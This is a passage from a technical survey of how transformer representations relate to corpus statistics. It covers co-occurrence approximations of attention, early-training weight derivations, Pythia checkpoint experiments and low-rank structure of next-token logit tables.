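P comes from running a trained model, so the rollout's prediction relies on measurements of that model. If we could replace P with a table of word counts, we would be closer to a theory that starts from text. The 2025 paper *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* starts from a co-occurrence table whose rows summarize the words found around each token. It treats attention as a way to apply these corpus-wide statistics to a particular sequence.

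Adler and colleagues tested a simple version. They counted how often each pair of tracked tokens occurs within five words of each other, scaled each row to add up to one, and used the same table for all heads and layers. They kept the measured share of attention that each head gives to the tracked words, so even this version uses some information from the trained model.

The co-occurrence table is the best of the alternatives for GPT-2 and Gemma. In GPT-2, running tokens without context scores 0.797, using co-occurrence scores 0.834, and using the measured P scores 0.907. Adler and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence reproduces much of the effect of attention, but it supplies about a third of the measured P's improvement over no context in GPT-2 and about a quarter in Gemma.

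Qwen's score of 0.258 exaggerates the failure of co-occurrence. A few coordinates of Qwen's residual stream have very large values, and each block divides its input by the overall size of the vector, so when the rollout gets these coordinates wrong, the error spreads to all the others. When Adler and colleagues held 53 such coordinates at their corpus averages, the score for co-occurrence rose to 0.498, still below the 0.521 for no context. Nearly all the remaining shortfall came from the first layer. With the measured P in that layer and co-occurrence in the other 39, the score was 0.761, compared with 0.826 for the measured P throughout.

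The paper calls the correlation between P and co-occurrence strong, but supports this with the rollout comparison rather than a correlation coefficient. The abstract makes a stronger claim, that a faithful account of the geometry can't rest only on statistics such as co-occurrence, but the experiment rules out only one co-occurrence table, built with a five-word window. Different heads may follow different statistics. For example, some GPT-2 heads attend mostly to the previous token, and the average attention of such a head is close to a table of which word precedes which. Other heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. Using a different text statistic for each head might work much better than using one table for all of them, although a theory would still have to explain why training assigns those statistics to particular heads and layers.

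P carries over between kinds of text. When the tables are measured on books published before 1919, GPT-2's predicted centroids for modern web text score 0.826, compared with 0.910 when the tables come from similar web text and 0.799 for no context. This is some evidence that P reflects stable properties of the model or of English, but it doesn't show which, because the model is the same in both cases.

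### How much the residual connection preserves

A deep layer might have the geometry of word embeddings for a simpler reason. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the original embedding is still one term in the sum. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) argues from this structure that the network preserves information and refines it gradually. If the additions were small, or the same for every word, distances between words would hardly change.

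Adler and colleagues report that in GPT-2, a centroid's average distance from the center of the cloud grows from 2.7 at the input to 26.6 after the first layer. Even if the embedding survived intact, it would supply only about a tenth of that distance and 1% of the variance. Later blocks rescale their input, which would greatly shrink the differences between words that come from the embedding.

*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) reports similar evidence from an earlier experiment, which fed random tokens to GPT-2 and compared the vectors at different layers. The average length of a vector grew elevenfold in the first layer and 110-fold by the last. The cosine between a token's input vector and its vector at any later layer was close to zero. The paper concludes that residual connections can't explain why the geometry it studies is similar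 across layers.

A cosine near zero shows that the vectors have changed direction, but the shape they form may be the same. For example, rotating a circle of month vectors into two new dimensions would make every such cosine zero without changing the Gram matrix. GPT-2's first layer could therefore reproduce the embedding's geometry in other directions and at a larger scale, as long as it adds similar vectors to similar words.

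The embedding could make up more of the representation in Gemma 2 2B. The same average distance is 78 at the input, falls to 55 after six layers and reaches 281 only at the end. Additions unrelated to the embeddings would have increased the distance from the start, so the early layers probably cancel part of the embeddings. The measurements don't show how much of the original shape survives, but a month circle from Gemma's embedding table could still reach the middle layers.

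In GPT-2's last layer, the length of the average centroid more than doubles, and the spread around it grows by nearly half. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) cites observations that don't fit this result, in which the residual stream often passes through the last layers almost unchanged.

None of the controls tests the residual connection alone. The closest one gives every word the same row of P. Attention then adds the same vector to every word, and centering removes that vector, so differences between words can come only from the embeddings and the MLPs. This version scores 0.786 in GPT-2, 0.682 in Gemma and 0.430 in Qwen. Much of GPT-2's average geometry therefore does not depend on word-specific attention, while most of Qwen's accuracy does. Every version keeps the MLPs, so how much the embeddings and the MLPs each contribute to these scores is unknown.

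### What the MLPs do to the averages

The mean-field formula describes attention well. Adler and colleagues test it by starting each layer from the true centroids, so that errors can't accumulate. In all five models, the predicted attention output has an average centered cosine of 0.78 to 0.87 with the true output, and its size is about right.

They then separated the sources of error in GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen. With exact attention, applying the MLP once to the centroid lowers the cosine of the next layer's centroids by about 0.02 to 0.03 per layer. Applying the value map to the centroid lowers the cosine by at most about 0.005 more, and so does dropping the covariance. The rollout's inaccuracy comes mostly from MLP errors accumulating over many layers.

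The invented example shows where this error comes from. The centroid of "July" had a winter coordinate of −0.24 before the MLP, and the MLP left it unchanged. Suppose half of the occurrences of "July" are at 0.36 and half at −0.84, which also averages −0.24. The MLP adds 0.36 to the first half and nothing to the second, so the true centroid moves up by 0.18. The difference between applying a curved function to an average and averaging its outputs is called the Jensen gap.

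The same effect occurs in the value map, but it barely changes the output's direction because normalization is the only nonlinear step there. For GPT-2's MLPs, the average cosine between the two ways of calculating the output is 0.77, falling to 0.65 in the middle layers. Most of the disagreement is an offset in size that all words share, so the error in the centroids is much smaller.

A full theory of centroids therefore needs more than the centroids themselves. To predict what an MLP does to the average vector of "July", we need to know how far the vectors of "July" spread around that average, and in which directions. This spread depends on the contexts in which the word appears, and neither P nor M* contains it.

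In Llama 3.2 3B this matters so much that the rollout fails, with an average score of 0.499, although the mean-field formula predicts attention as well as it does in the other models. The MLP of the second layer (layer 1, counting from 0) multiplies the incoming error by 17. About 25 of its 8,192 internal units account for nearly all the extra error that its curvature causes, and the worst errors affect punctuation and other very common tokens. When Adler and colleagues repeated the experiment without punctuation, the error moved to words such as "but" and "is". Llama 3.1 8B does not have this amplification and scores higher, at 0.719. Adler and colleagues conclude that both models need a correction for the Jensen gap, but leave open why the 3B model is so sensitive.

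### Would a month circle survive?

We can use the mean-field formula to work out how attention would change the shapes predicted by the word-embedding theory. Suppose that the attention from one month to another depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The month block of P is then circulant, like the month block of M*, so it turns every wave around the year into a wave of the same frequency. If the centroids of the months start on a circle and the value map is linear, the contributions they receive from one another through attention lie on a circle or an ellipse. Adding these contributions to the residual stream keeps the ring, though its size and proportions may change.

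Unlike M*, this block need not be symmetric, because a token can attend only to earlier text. If "March" attends to "February" more than to "April", the contribution is also rotated relative to the original ring. Seasonal words such as "snow" would preserve the frequencies too, if they are spread evenly over the year.

Under these assumptions, attention changes only the strengths of the waves already present, while MLPs can add new frequencies that the word counts do not predict. The square of a cosine, for instance, contains a wave with twice as many cycles.

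Adler and colleagues do not test this. They score all 1,000 tokens together and do not examine the curve of any single concept. They discuss months only when comparing the actual average output of each GPT-2 head with a mean-field prediction. In three of the 144 heads, months as a group deviate from the prediction more than other words. This deviation does not show how the months are ordered, but it is a reason not to assume that a good overall score applies to them.

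The centered cosine could also stay high even if the ring were lost, because months are similar to one another and lie together in one region of the cloud. For example, if the radius of their circle were 0.3 times the distance from its center to the center of the cloud, and the circle were perpendicular to that direction, a prediction that put all twelve months at the circle's center would score 0.96 despite having no ring. A direct test would compare the order of the predicted month centroids and the relative strengths of their waves with those of the true centroids at each layer.

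### The part that depends on context

Averages describe less of the network as depth increases. With every coordinate weighted equally, token identity explains about 90% of the variance of GPT-2's vectors at the input and about 25% by the last layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the share falls from 85% in the early layers to about 15% in the deep ones. The centroid of "March" also differs from the vector that Karkada and colleagues recorded at the end of one fixed prompt. An accurate theory of centroids would not by itself explain the ring they found in Gemma, or why "May" moves toward the ring in a longer prompt.

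For a single context, Adler and colleagues split each head's output into an expected part and a remainder. The expected part uses only the types present in the context, not their order. Each type gets attention in proportion to W(s,t) times its number of copies, and its value is averaged over the corpus.

The remainder is the sum of two terms. One comes from attention that differs from the expected weights, as when a head attends to a particular earlier name. The other comes from values that differ from the average for their type, because earlier layers have adapted those tokens to the context. On ordinary text, the attention term is larger in both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

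The remainder is essential for prediction. When Adler and colleagues replaced the output of every head with its expected part, the loss on ordinary text rose by 2.36 in both models, which means the probability of the correct next token fell, on a geometric average, to about a tenth of its previous value. Early in the training of the Pythia models, the same replacement barely raises the loss.

The remainder can also transfer a task from one prompt to another. Adler and colleagues averaged it over prompts with several examples of opposites, such as "hot: cold", and added the result to the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B on a prompt with no examples. The model then gave the correct opposite for 82% of new words when the heads were chosen by an existing method.

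The heads with the largest remainders include induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. Induction heads use information from other heads that mark each token with the one before it. These other heads have small remainders, and their average behavior is nearly a table of word pairs. The behavior of induction heads depends on which word pairs occur in the particular text.

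## Early training, when a transformer still reflects simple corpus statistics

Corpus averages can replace a transformer's attention early in training, but not once the model is trained, because attention then depends too much on the particular text. For the early stage, *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives the weights of a simplified transformer using only the text, the architecture and the training rule. It shows that each weight matrix starts out as a combination of tables computed from counts in the training text.

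### The simplified transformer

The model keeps the residual stream, attention to earlier text only, and a learned preference for certain distances between tokens. It has one head per layer and no MLPs, normalization or trainable embedding table. Each token enters as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that token's place and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The residual stream therefore has one coordinate per vocabulary token, and every weight matrix is a table of associations between pairs of tokens. One-hot vectors are all equally far apart, so no two months start closer together than any others, and any circle has to come from the layers.

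Training adjusts four sets of weights. The output matrix converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token. Each layer has a value matrix, a query–key matrix that sets how strongly one token attends to another, and a list of position weights, one for each distance. Im and colleagues train all of them at once from zero or very small weights, using gradient descent on the standard next-token loss with a constant learning rate η.

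### Why the first gradients are word counts

With all weights at zero, the model gives each of the |V| vocabulary tokens the probability 1/|V|, and every head spreads its attention evenly over the text so far. The first gradient of the output matrix depends on the difference between this uniform prediction and the actual next token. Averaged over the corpus, this gradient is a table of how often each token follows each other token, minus the frequencies uniform prediction would give.

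The other weights don't change in the first step, because they affect the prediction only through the output matrix, which is still zero. The value matrices start to change in the second step. The query–key matrices and position weights start in the third, since they have no effect until the value matrices are nonzero.

While the weights are small, predictions are nearly uniform and attention is nearly even. Each gradient then keeps the same form from step to step and changes only in size. The leading-term approximation keeps this dominant part of the gradient, and the theorem bounds the rest.

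After s steps, the output matrix is close to sη times its table. The gradient of the value matrices is proportional to the output matrix, which grows at each step, so their coefficient is s(s − 1)/2·η². The gradient of the query–key matrices contains both the output and value matrices, so their coefficient is about s⁴η⁴/8 when s is large. If sη is 0.02, the three coefficients are 0.02, 0.0002 and 0.00000002. Every layer has the same leading terms.

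### The three basis functions

The bigram mapping, B, records which token directly follows which:

B(i,j) = P(i)·P(j | i) − P(i)/|V|

Here P(i) is the frequency of token i, and P(j | i) is the probability that j comes right after i. In children's stories, the row for "red" has high values for "ball" and "truck".

The interchangeability mapping, S = BᵀB, compares the tokens that come directly before i with those that come directly before j:

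S(i,j) = Σ B(k,i)·B(k,j)

with the sum over all tokens k. Words that fill the same slot in a sentence, such as "happy" and "sad", get a high value, and so do frequent words in general.

The context mapping, Φ, covers longer distances. Φ(i,j) is the share of preceding tokens that are j, summed over every place where i comes next and divided by the number of positions in the corpus, minus a constant that makes each column sum to zero. The row for "fish" has high values for "pond" and "lake".

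| Weights | Leading term | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | B | Favors the tokens that usually come next |
| Value matrices | ΦᵀBᵀ | Map an attended token to the tokens that come just before the words it leads to |
| Query–key matrices | Q, computed from SΦ | Raise attention to tokens that help to predict the next one |
| Position weights | The same scores as Q, averaged by distance | Raise attention to useful distances |

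Q is the corpus average of adjusted scores from SΦ. For each next token in the corpus, SΦ scores every earlier token by how strongly it goes with that next token and its substitutes. The average score over the earlier tokens is subtracted from each score, and the difference is divided by the number of earlier tokens. The result is assigned to the current token because the next token is not yet available when the model computes attention.

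### Two sentences worked through

Suppose an invented corpus has two texts, "snow in January" and "sun in July", and a vocabulary of these five words. Four positions have a next word, and "in" occupies two of them, so P(in) is 0.5, while "snow" and "sun" have 0.25 each. Each month follows "in" half the time, so B(in, January) = 0.5·0.5 − 0.5/5 = 0.15. The other entries follow the same way, and the rows for the two months are zero because nothing comes after them.

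| B | snow | sun | in | January | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| snow | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| sun | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The columns for January and July are identical, so S(January, July) = 0.15² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.0275, the same as S(January, January). The two months therefore count as perfectly interchangeable, although they never occur together.

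The context mapping does separate January from July. "Snow" makes up half of the text before January and none of the text before July. After centering, Φ(January, snow) is 0.05 and Φ(July, snow) is −0.075, and the values for "sun" are the other way round.

Early attention still can't use this difference to predict the month. An attended token contributes ΦᵀBᵀ times B, or ΦᵀS, to the next-token scores, and S treats the months alike. After "snow in", the leading terms therefore give January and July the same score. In real text, months don't have exactly the same preceding words, but the example shows that adjacent-word statistics filter the first associations.

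These tables also suggest what could replace M*. The value matrix assigns each token a vector, and the Gram matrix of these vectors is ΦᵀSΦ. Two tokens get similar vectors if the words that follow them, at any distance, are interchangeable. If the month block of the Gram matrix depended only on the time between two months, then by the argument from circulant matrices, what every layer adds would contain a ring. Im and colleagues don't test this. B and Φ don't divide by the chance value as M* does, so more frequent months get longer vectors, and the ring would probably be uneven.

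### How long the formulas hold

The theorem covers only a very short period of training. It requires sη, the number of steps times the learning rate, to be at most 1/(12L) and at most 5/(8√T), where L is the number of layers and T is the length of the texts. In their main experiment, Im and colleagues trained three layers on texts of 200 words with η = 0.005, so the guarantee ends after five steps. For random starting weights, the error bound on the query–key matrices is larger than the term it is supposed to bound, so the evidence for those matrices has to come from experiments.

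In practice the formulas stay accurate for much longer. The training data were TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with the vocabulary limited to the 3,000 most common words. Over 100 passes through the data, about 3,200 steps, the cosine between the learned matrices and their leading terms never fell below 0.998. With a learning rate ten times higher, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. The loss fell from 8.00 (the value for uniform guessing) to 5.35.

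At the end of the faster run, the researchers removed each matrix's leading-term component. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss to 8.29, which is worse than guessing. Removing it from one of the value matrices raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53. When it was removed from the query–key matrices, the loss stayed between 5.350 and 5.361. The attention weights therefore had nearly the predicted pattern but were too small for it to affect the loss much.

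### The check on Pythia-1.4B

Pythia is a family of open language models with published checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at many points in training). Pythia-1.4B has a learned embedding table and 24 layers, each with an MLP, normalization and several attention heads, so its weights don't correspond directly to tokens in the vocabulary. Instead of using the weights directly, Im and colleagues ran each token through the model by itself and recorded its vector after every layer. They computed the covariance of these vectors between tokens, did the same for the rows of ΦᵀBᵀ estimated from 100,000 samples of OpenWebText, and took the cosine similarity between the two resulting matrices. They compared attention with Q in a similar way.

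The paper reports very strong agreement early in training in all layers, except for attention in the first layer. Between steps 1 and 512 the agreement weakens, starting in the earlier layers. The paper shows these results as color maps without average cosines, so it is hard to judge how good the match is at any step. A second corpus, FineWeb, gave similar maps.

Leaving out each layer's MLP output makes little difference except in the first layer. The researchers hypothesize that this first MLP initially plays the role of the value matrix in their theory. The hypothesis matters because the derivation omits MLPs, which real transformers have.

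### Replacing attention with an order-free average

Matching weights don't guarantee matching behavior, so Adler and colleagues tested behavior directly in Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, at 19 checkpoints each. At positions holding one of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, which make up about 65% of the text, they replaced the output of every head with its expected part, which ignores token order. They left the other positions unchanged and measured the loss on 100,000 tokens of new text.

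Up to about step 100, the replacement changes the loss by a few thousandths of a nat. One nat, the unit of loss under the natural logarithm, corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in the probability of the correct token. Over the same steps the loss falls by more than three nats, or a factor of over 20 in that probability. The models are learning quickly, but nothing they learn requires using the order of earlier tokens. At step 64, the replacement slightly lowers the loss, by 0.001 nats in the 1.4B model and 0.006 in the 12B.

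The gap opens at about step 128 in all three models. It widens through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form (attention heads that look up what followed an earlier copy of the current token). Repeating the experiment on the 160M model with the 4,000 most frequent tokens, which cover 80% of positions, did not change the timing.

OLMo-2-7B, which differs from Pythia in architecture and training data, shows a similar pattern. At its first published checkpoint, after 0.63 billion tokens, the replacement raises the loss by 0.003 nats. After about 100 billion tokens it raises the loss by 2.66 nats, compared with 2.49 for Pythia-1.4B and 2.81 for Pythia-12B. There is no earlier OLMo checkpoint, so the fastest part of early learning has been tested only in Pythia.

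The change starts at the same point in training in all three Pythia models. Adler and colleagues take this as a sign that its timing depends on the amount of data seen, not on model size. But all three models process about 2.1 million tokens per step, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the number of updates.

### Why the average works at first

The average works because attention has hardly changed from its random starting state. At the start, the attention a head gives to each appearance of a token varies by a factor of only about 1.5 across token types, so a word receives attention roughly in proportion to how often it appears. By the end of training, this attention varies by a factor of more than 20 in the same heads.

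Adler and colleagues also compared the table of attention per appearance between successive checkpoints, on a scale where 1 means no change. Similarity stays at 0.99 to 1.00 until step 32 in the two larger models and until step 64 in the smallest. It then drops during the reorganization, to about 0.7 in the smaller models and 0.40 in the 12B.

The derivation reconciles this result with the finding that early attention weights match Q. The query–key matrices grow with the fourth power of sη, so they can point in the predicted direction long before they are large enough to redirect attention. The models store what they learn in this period in the embeddings, value matrices and MLPs.

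Near-even attention also makes the mean field little more than a co-occurrence table for the preceding text. For about the first hundred training steps, one can therefore predict average attention from word counts without running a model.

The departure from the average is harder to interpret. Adler and colleagues link it to the arrival of in-context learning, the use of patterns found in the prompt itself. But the departure begins at step 128, and in the study they cite, induction heads begin to form at step 954. Any use of word order would cause a departure, including simple attention to the previous token, which induction heads require. The first few hundred steps of the departure may therefore reflect short phrases rather than in-context learning.

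### From single tokens to longer combinations

Several studies found experimentally that language models learn simple statistics first. Belrose and colleagues, for example, showed that Pythia models first match the frequencies of single tokens, then those of adjacent pairs. The derivation reproduces the second stage but not the first. With one-hot inputs, each token has its own row in the output matrix, so the model can't learn from the first update that "the" is common after every word.

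In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) extended the sequence to larger combinations of tokens. They made "clones" of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each clone is an artificial corpus that keeps only the dependencies among at most a chosen number of tokens, such as two or three. To create a clone, they trained a network whose depth limits how many tokens can interact, then sampled text from it.

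They then trained a standard four-layer transformer to fill in missing words in the real articles, and tested it on the clones. For about 20 passes through the data, its loss was nearly the same on all the clones. The loss stopped falling after about 60 passes on clones with only simple dependencies, but kept falling on clones with more complex dependencies. By then, the model had learned what it could from pairs of tokens and was still learning from larger groups.

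Rende and colleagues also trained a three-layer network on artificial data in which tokens interact in groups of four. The last layer changed first and learned the pair statistics, and the earlier layers followed one at a time. In Im and colleagues' derivation, all layers start changing at the same time. The results differ because Rende and colleagues' network applies a squaring function between layers, and this function has zero slope at zero, so it blocks the early layers' gradients at first. Which layer learns pair statistics first therefore depends on the architecture, and it is not always a shallow one.

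### Does early geometry last?

The month circle in Gemma 2 2B was observed in a fully trained model, long after the stage the derivation describes. It could be left over from early training, or later training could have maintained or rebuilt it. Im and colleagues justify their focus on early training by citing research in which abilities appear early and persist. One of their examples is induction heads, but in Pythia these form after the last checkpoint the paper examines, so their persistence isn't evidence that the first associations survive.

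The evidence from weights covers only a small part of training. In the TinyStories model, the leading terms were still present and useful at a loss of 5.35, but a model with that loss predicts poorly. In Pythia, the comparison ends at step 512 of 143,000.

The clone experiments give indirect support for persistence. The loss on the simple clones levels off instead of rising, so the model keeps what it learned about pairs while it learns about larger groups. The support is indirect because the loss measures only predictions, and a network could preserve its predictions while rearranging its vectors.

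The attention pattern is nearly even until the reorganization, so any shape that survives from the first hundred steps must be in the embeddings or in what the value matrices and MLPs add. Those parts also have to work with attention that later becomes selective. In Pythia-160M, the loss with averaged attention reaches its minimum at step 2,000 and then rises until step 32,000, so the rest of the network comes to depend on inputs that averaged attention doesn't provide.

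Pythia's checkpoints would allow a direct test with the twelve months. One could record the months' vectors in every layer at steps 64, 512 and 143,000, and at several points between, then compare their Gram matrices with ΦᵀSΦ and with M*. A ring that is present by step 64 and keeps its order and proportions through the reorganization would be evidence that the early geometry persists. If the ring broke up after step 128 and formed again later, the counts that explain the first ring would not be enough to explain the second.

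## A matrix of contexts and next words, and the final layer

The most direct replacement for M* is a table with a row for each context instead of each word. A context is the whole text up to some point, and the columns are the tokens that could come next.

A language model's last layer produces a context vector, h, for the text so far, and the model stores an output vector, w, for each token in the vocabulary. The inner product of h and w is the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A context-token matrix of logits is therefore a matrix of inner products, as in word2vec, except that one vector in each product represents the text so far instead of a single word.

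### The rank limit

If the vectors have d coordinates, the table of logits has rank at most d, so every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 coordinates and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its table of logits has rank at most 768, while an unrestricted table could have rank up to 50,257. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts one number from each row, which raises the rank by at most one. A model with d coordinates therefore can't match a corpus exactly if the table of true log-probabilities has a rank above d + 1.

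Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, credit Yang and colleagues' *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) with formalizing this limit. The limit restricts what the final layer can express but does not determine which vectors training finds.

### A free vector for every context

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, derive those vectors by leaving out the network. They treat each context vector as a free variable, which training can move anywhere, and minimize

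average prediction loss + (λ/2)·(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²)

where W holds the output vectors, H holds the context vectors, and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all coordinates. They then let the penalty λ shrink to zero, as a stand-in for training for a very long time. Researchers have proved that the two are equivalent in some simpler problems, but here Zhao and colleagues use the equivalence as a heuristic.

Without the penalty, the loss has no minimum at finite vectors. Most tokens never follow a given context in the corpus, and a probability of exactly zero requires a logit of minus infinity. Setting the derivative to zero, as Levy and Goldberg did for word2vec, therefore fails. As λ shrinks, the table of logits instead approaches a sum of two parts:

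L ≈ L_in + R·L_mm, with R growing without limit

L_in stays finite and sets the probability ratios among the tokens that follow a context. If "Monday" follows the context twice as often as "Friday", the logit of "Monday" is higher by ln 2. The growing part, R·L_mm, separates the tokens that follow the context from those that never do.

This part grows, so it eventually determines the directions of the vectors. It depends only on the support matrix, S, which has a 1 wherever a token follows a context at least once and a 0 elsewhere. L_mm has the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of all tables that give every observed next token of a context the same logit and every other token a logit at least 1 lower. The nuclear norm appears because it equals the lowest value of ½(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²) among all sets of vectors that produce a given table.

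The singular value decomposition splits a rectangular table into modes, much as an eigendecomposition splits a symmetric one. Each mode has a singular value σ and assigns a number v(j) to every context j and a number u(z) to every token z. The mode gives each context the coordinate √σ·v(j) and each token the coordinate √σ·u(z). Word embeddings follow the same formula, with the eigenvalue of M* in place of σ.

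Finding L_mm exactly takes a lot of computation, so Zhao and colleagues use a simpler matrix, the centered support matrix, which they get by subtracting each row's average from that row of S. This matrix always satisfies the two conditions on L_mm. They prove it is the exact solution in a perfectly symmetric case and conjecture that it is usually close.

The theory predicts that the vectors for contexts with the same set of next tokens will point in the same direction, even if those tokens follow each context with very different frequencies. M* measures how strongly two words are associated, while S records only whether a token ever followed a context. A token that followed once gets the same entry in S as one that followed a thousand times, so a single typo in the corpus can change an entry from 0 to 1.

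### Twelve contexts that lead to months

An invented example shows how this can produce a circle. Suppose the vocabulary is the twelve months and there are twelve contexts, each of which allows three adjacent months as the next word. One context might describe a first snowfall and allow November, December or January. The next allows December, January or February, and so on around the year.

S is then circulant, like the month block of M*, so its modes are the same waves. Adding up a wave's values at three adjacent months multiplies the middle value by 1 + 2cos(2πk/12), where k is the number of cycles a year. The singular value is the absolute value of this factor. The constant wave, with k = 0, has the largest one, 3, but centering removes it. The rest are:

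| Cycles a year | Singular value | Share of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.73 | 39% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 29% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 14% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.73 | 11% |
| 6 | 1.00 | 7% |

The once-a-year pair ranks first, so the twelve contexts form a circle in calendar order. The output vectors of the months form a matching circle, and in that plane the context with January in the middle points toward January's output vector. The centered support matrix is the exact solution for this table, so the shares are exact too.

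Contexts three or six months apart have no next token in common, so the order around the circle comes from the chain of overlaps between neighbors. The circle accounts for less of the spread than the three fifths calculated for the Wikipedia months with an illustrative kernel, because each set of allowed months has sharp edges, which require high frequencies.

In Karkada and colleagues' Gemma prompts, the month is the last token of the context, not the next token as in the example. A period or a comma often follows "The month of the year is March", as it does with the other months. If all twelve prompts allowed exactly the same next tokens, the theory would predict that their final vectors align, which would leave no ring. The next token alone therefore doesn't explain a ring of months in the middle layers.

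### Small transformers compared with free vectors

Zhao and colleagues trained transformers on three datasets, each small enough to list every context, until the loss was close to the lowest value the data permit.

| Data | Vocabulary | Distinct contexts | Transformer | Distance from lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences written by hand | 30 | 16 | 4 layers, 128 coordinates | about 0.0001 |
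| Selected contexts from TinyStories | 104 | about 400 | 4 layers, 128 coordinates | about 0.0001 |
| 100 whole stories from TinyStories | 128 | about 100,000 | 12 layers, 256 coordinates | about 0.001 |

The paper compares a heat map of the cosines between all pairs of context vectors with the theory's prediction. For the two smaller datasets, the maps from the transformer, from free vectors trained on the same data, and from the theory look alike. An image-similarity score rises toward 1 during training, though the paper shows this as curves and gives no final values. Contexts such as "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" have nearly parallel vectors.

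The selected TinyStories contexts are a weaker test than they appear. To get several contexts with the same next tokens, the researchers took frequent five-word contexts and replaced some words with synonyms. Contexts with the same next tokens therefore also share many of their own words, and either overlap could have brought their vectors together.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 200 stories, one character at a time, with contexts of 1 to 16 characters. The heat map broadly matched the prediction, but contexts that end in the same characters stayed similar on average even when different characters could follow them. The researchers don't know whether this was because the network was too small or the training was incomplete.

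The plot for the 100 whole stories shows 100 contexts, ten for each of ten sets of next tokens. Contexts with the same set of next tokens aligned closely. The plot omits the output vectors because they showed no visible pattern in this experiment.

Even at these losses, frequencies should affect the angles. In the month example, if a context allows three equally likely months, their logits must be about 10.3 above the other nine to come within 0.0001 of the lowest loss. If one allowed month were instead 98 times as likely as another, their logits would differ by 4.6. The finite part would then be nearly half the size of the growing part, so two contexts with the same allowed months could point in noticeably different directions.

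### Categories of words, in order of size

The modes of the support matrix sometimes also have meanings. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) built a small dataset from sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The strongest mode of its support matrix separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals.

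They also analyzed the order in which the modes appear during training. For a squared-error loss and small starting vectors, mode k appears abruptly at a time proportional to 1/σ, so the model learns broad distinctions before fine ones. Karkada and colleagues' word2vec analysis gives nearly the same rule. The proof doesn't cover the loss that language models use, but a two-layer transformer followed the predicted order. It distinguished animals from plants by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data) and learned finer groups, such as aquatic animals, between epochs 40 and 200.

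On richer text, single modes had no clear meaning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis took 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts from each of two corpora, TinyStories and WikiText-2, and grouped words by their signs on the top five to seven modes. Some groups were recognizable, such as past-tense verbs, proper names and, in WikiText-2, months. Finding the months in one group is a weaker result than finding them arranged in a circle, because signs alone give little information about their order.

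They extended the analysis to GPT-2, but the support matrix for 500,000 contexts required too much computation to factorize. They used the singular vectors of GPT-2's output matrix instead and again found meaningful groups. This shows that GPT-2's output vectors have semantic structure, but it doesn't test whether that structure comes from the support matrix.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) derives a related result from assumptions about meaning instead of a table of counts. It assumes that every token corresponds to a list of yes-or-no concepts, and that a context determines some of these and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender, so "king" and "queen" are both possible.

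They prove that when two tokens differ in one concept, the difference between their output vectors, such as "king" minus "queen", becomes parallel to the difference for every other such pair. A context that settles the concept as "yes" must give zero probability to every token with "no", and vice versa. In a simplified part of the training problem, with the context vectors fixed, gradient descent can only keep lengthening the difference vector for each pair. Every pair is trained against the same two context vectors, so all the differences turn toward the same direction. As in Zhao and colleagues' analysis, the vectors grow because some tokens must have zero probability, and this growth determines their direction.

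Jiang and colleagues report that some of their theory's predictions also hold in the language model LLaMA-2. The theory explains parallel lines but not circles, since it includes no concept with twelve values in a cycle. It also gives every context and token its own entry in a lookup table, so it too leaves out the layers.

### Tables with longer continuations

A next-token table leaves out everything after the next token. Two contexts might both be followed by "the" and then continue differently. Golowich and colleagues therefore widened the table. Each row is still a piece of text, called a history. Each column pairs a possible continuation, called a future, with a token that might come after it. The entry is the model's logit for that token given the history followed by the future, minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

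The output layer guarantees a low rank when the futures are empty, but there is no such guarantee for longer futures, because the history and the future pass through all the layers together. Golowich and colleagues computed such tables for several open models with up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, mostly from Wikipedia, keeping the 50 most likely tokens for each future. The i-th singular value is roughly proportional to i^−α. The exponent α is about 0.536 for OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and is also slightly above one half for most of the other models.

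The ith squared singular value falls as i to the power −2α, so the sum of the squares stays finite only if α is above one half. When it is, some fixed rank gives a good approximation however large the table becomes. If α is below one half, the required rank grows with the table. An untrained copy of OLMo-1B has an α of 0.374, so training produces the low-rank structure. The fit of a low-rank approximation improves sharply early in training and then slowly worsens.

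A fixed rank can still be huge. If the power law with α = 0.536 continued forever, capturing half the sum of the squared singular values would require a rank of about 8,600, and capturing 90% would require tens of trillions. These numbers depend heavily on the exact exponent, but they show that "low rank" here mainly describes how the required rank grows. The same researchers also found that the error in the predicted probabilities falls steadily as the rank increases from 5 to 500.

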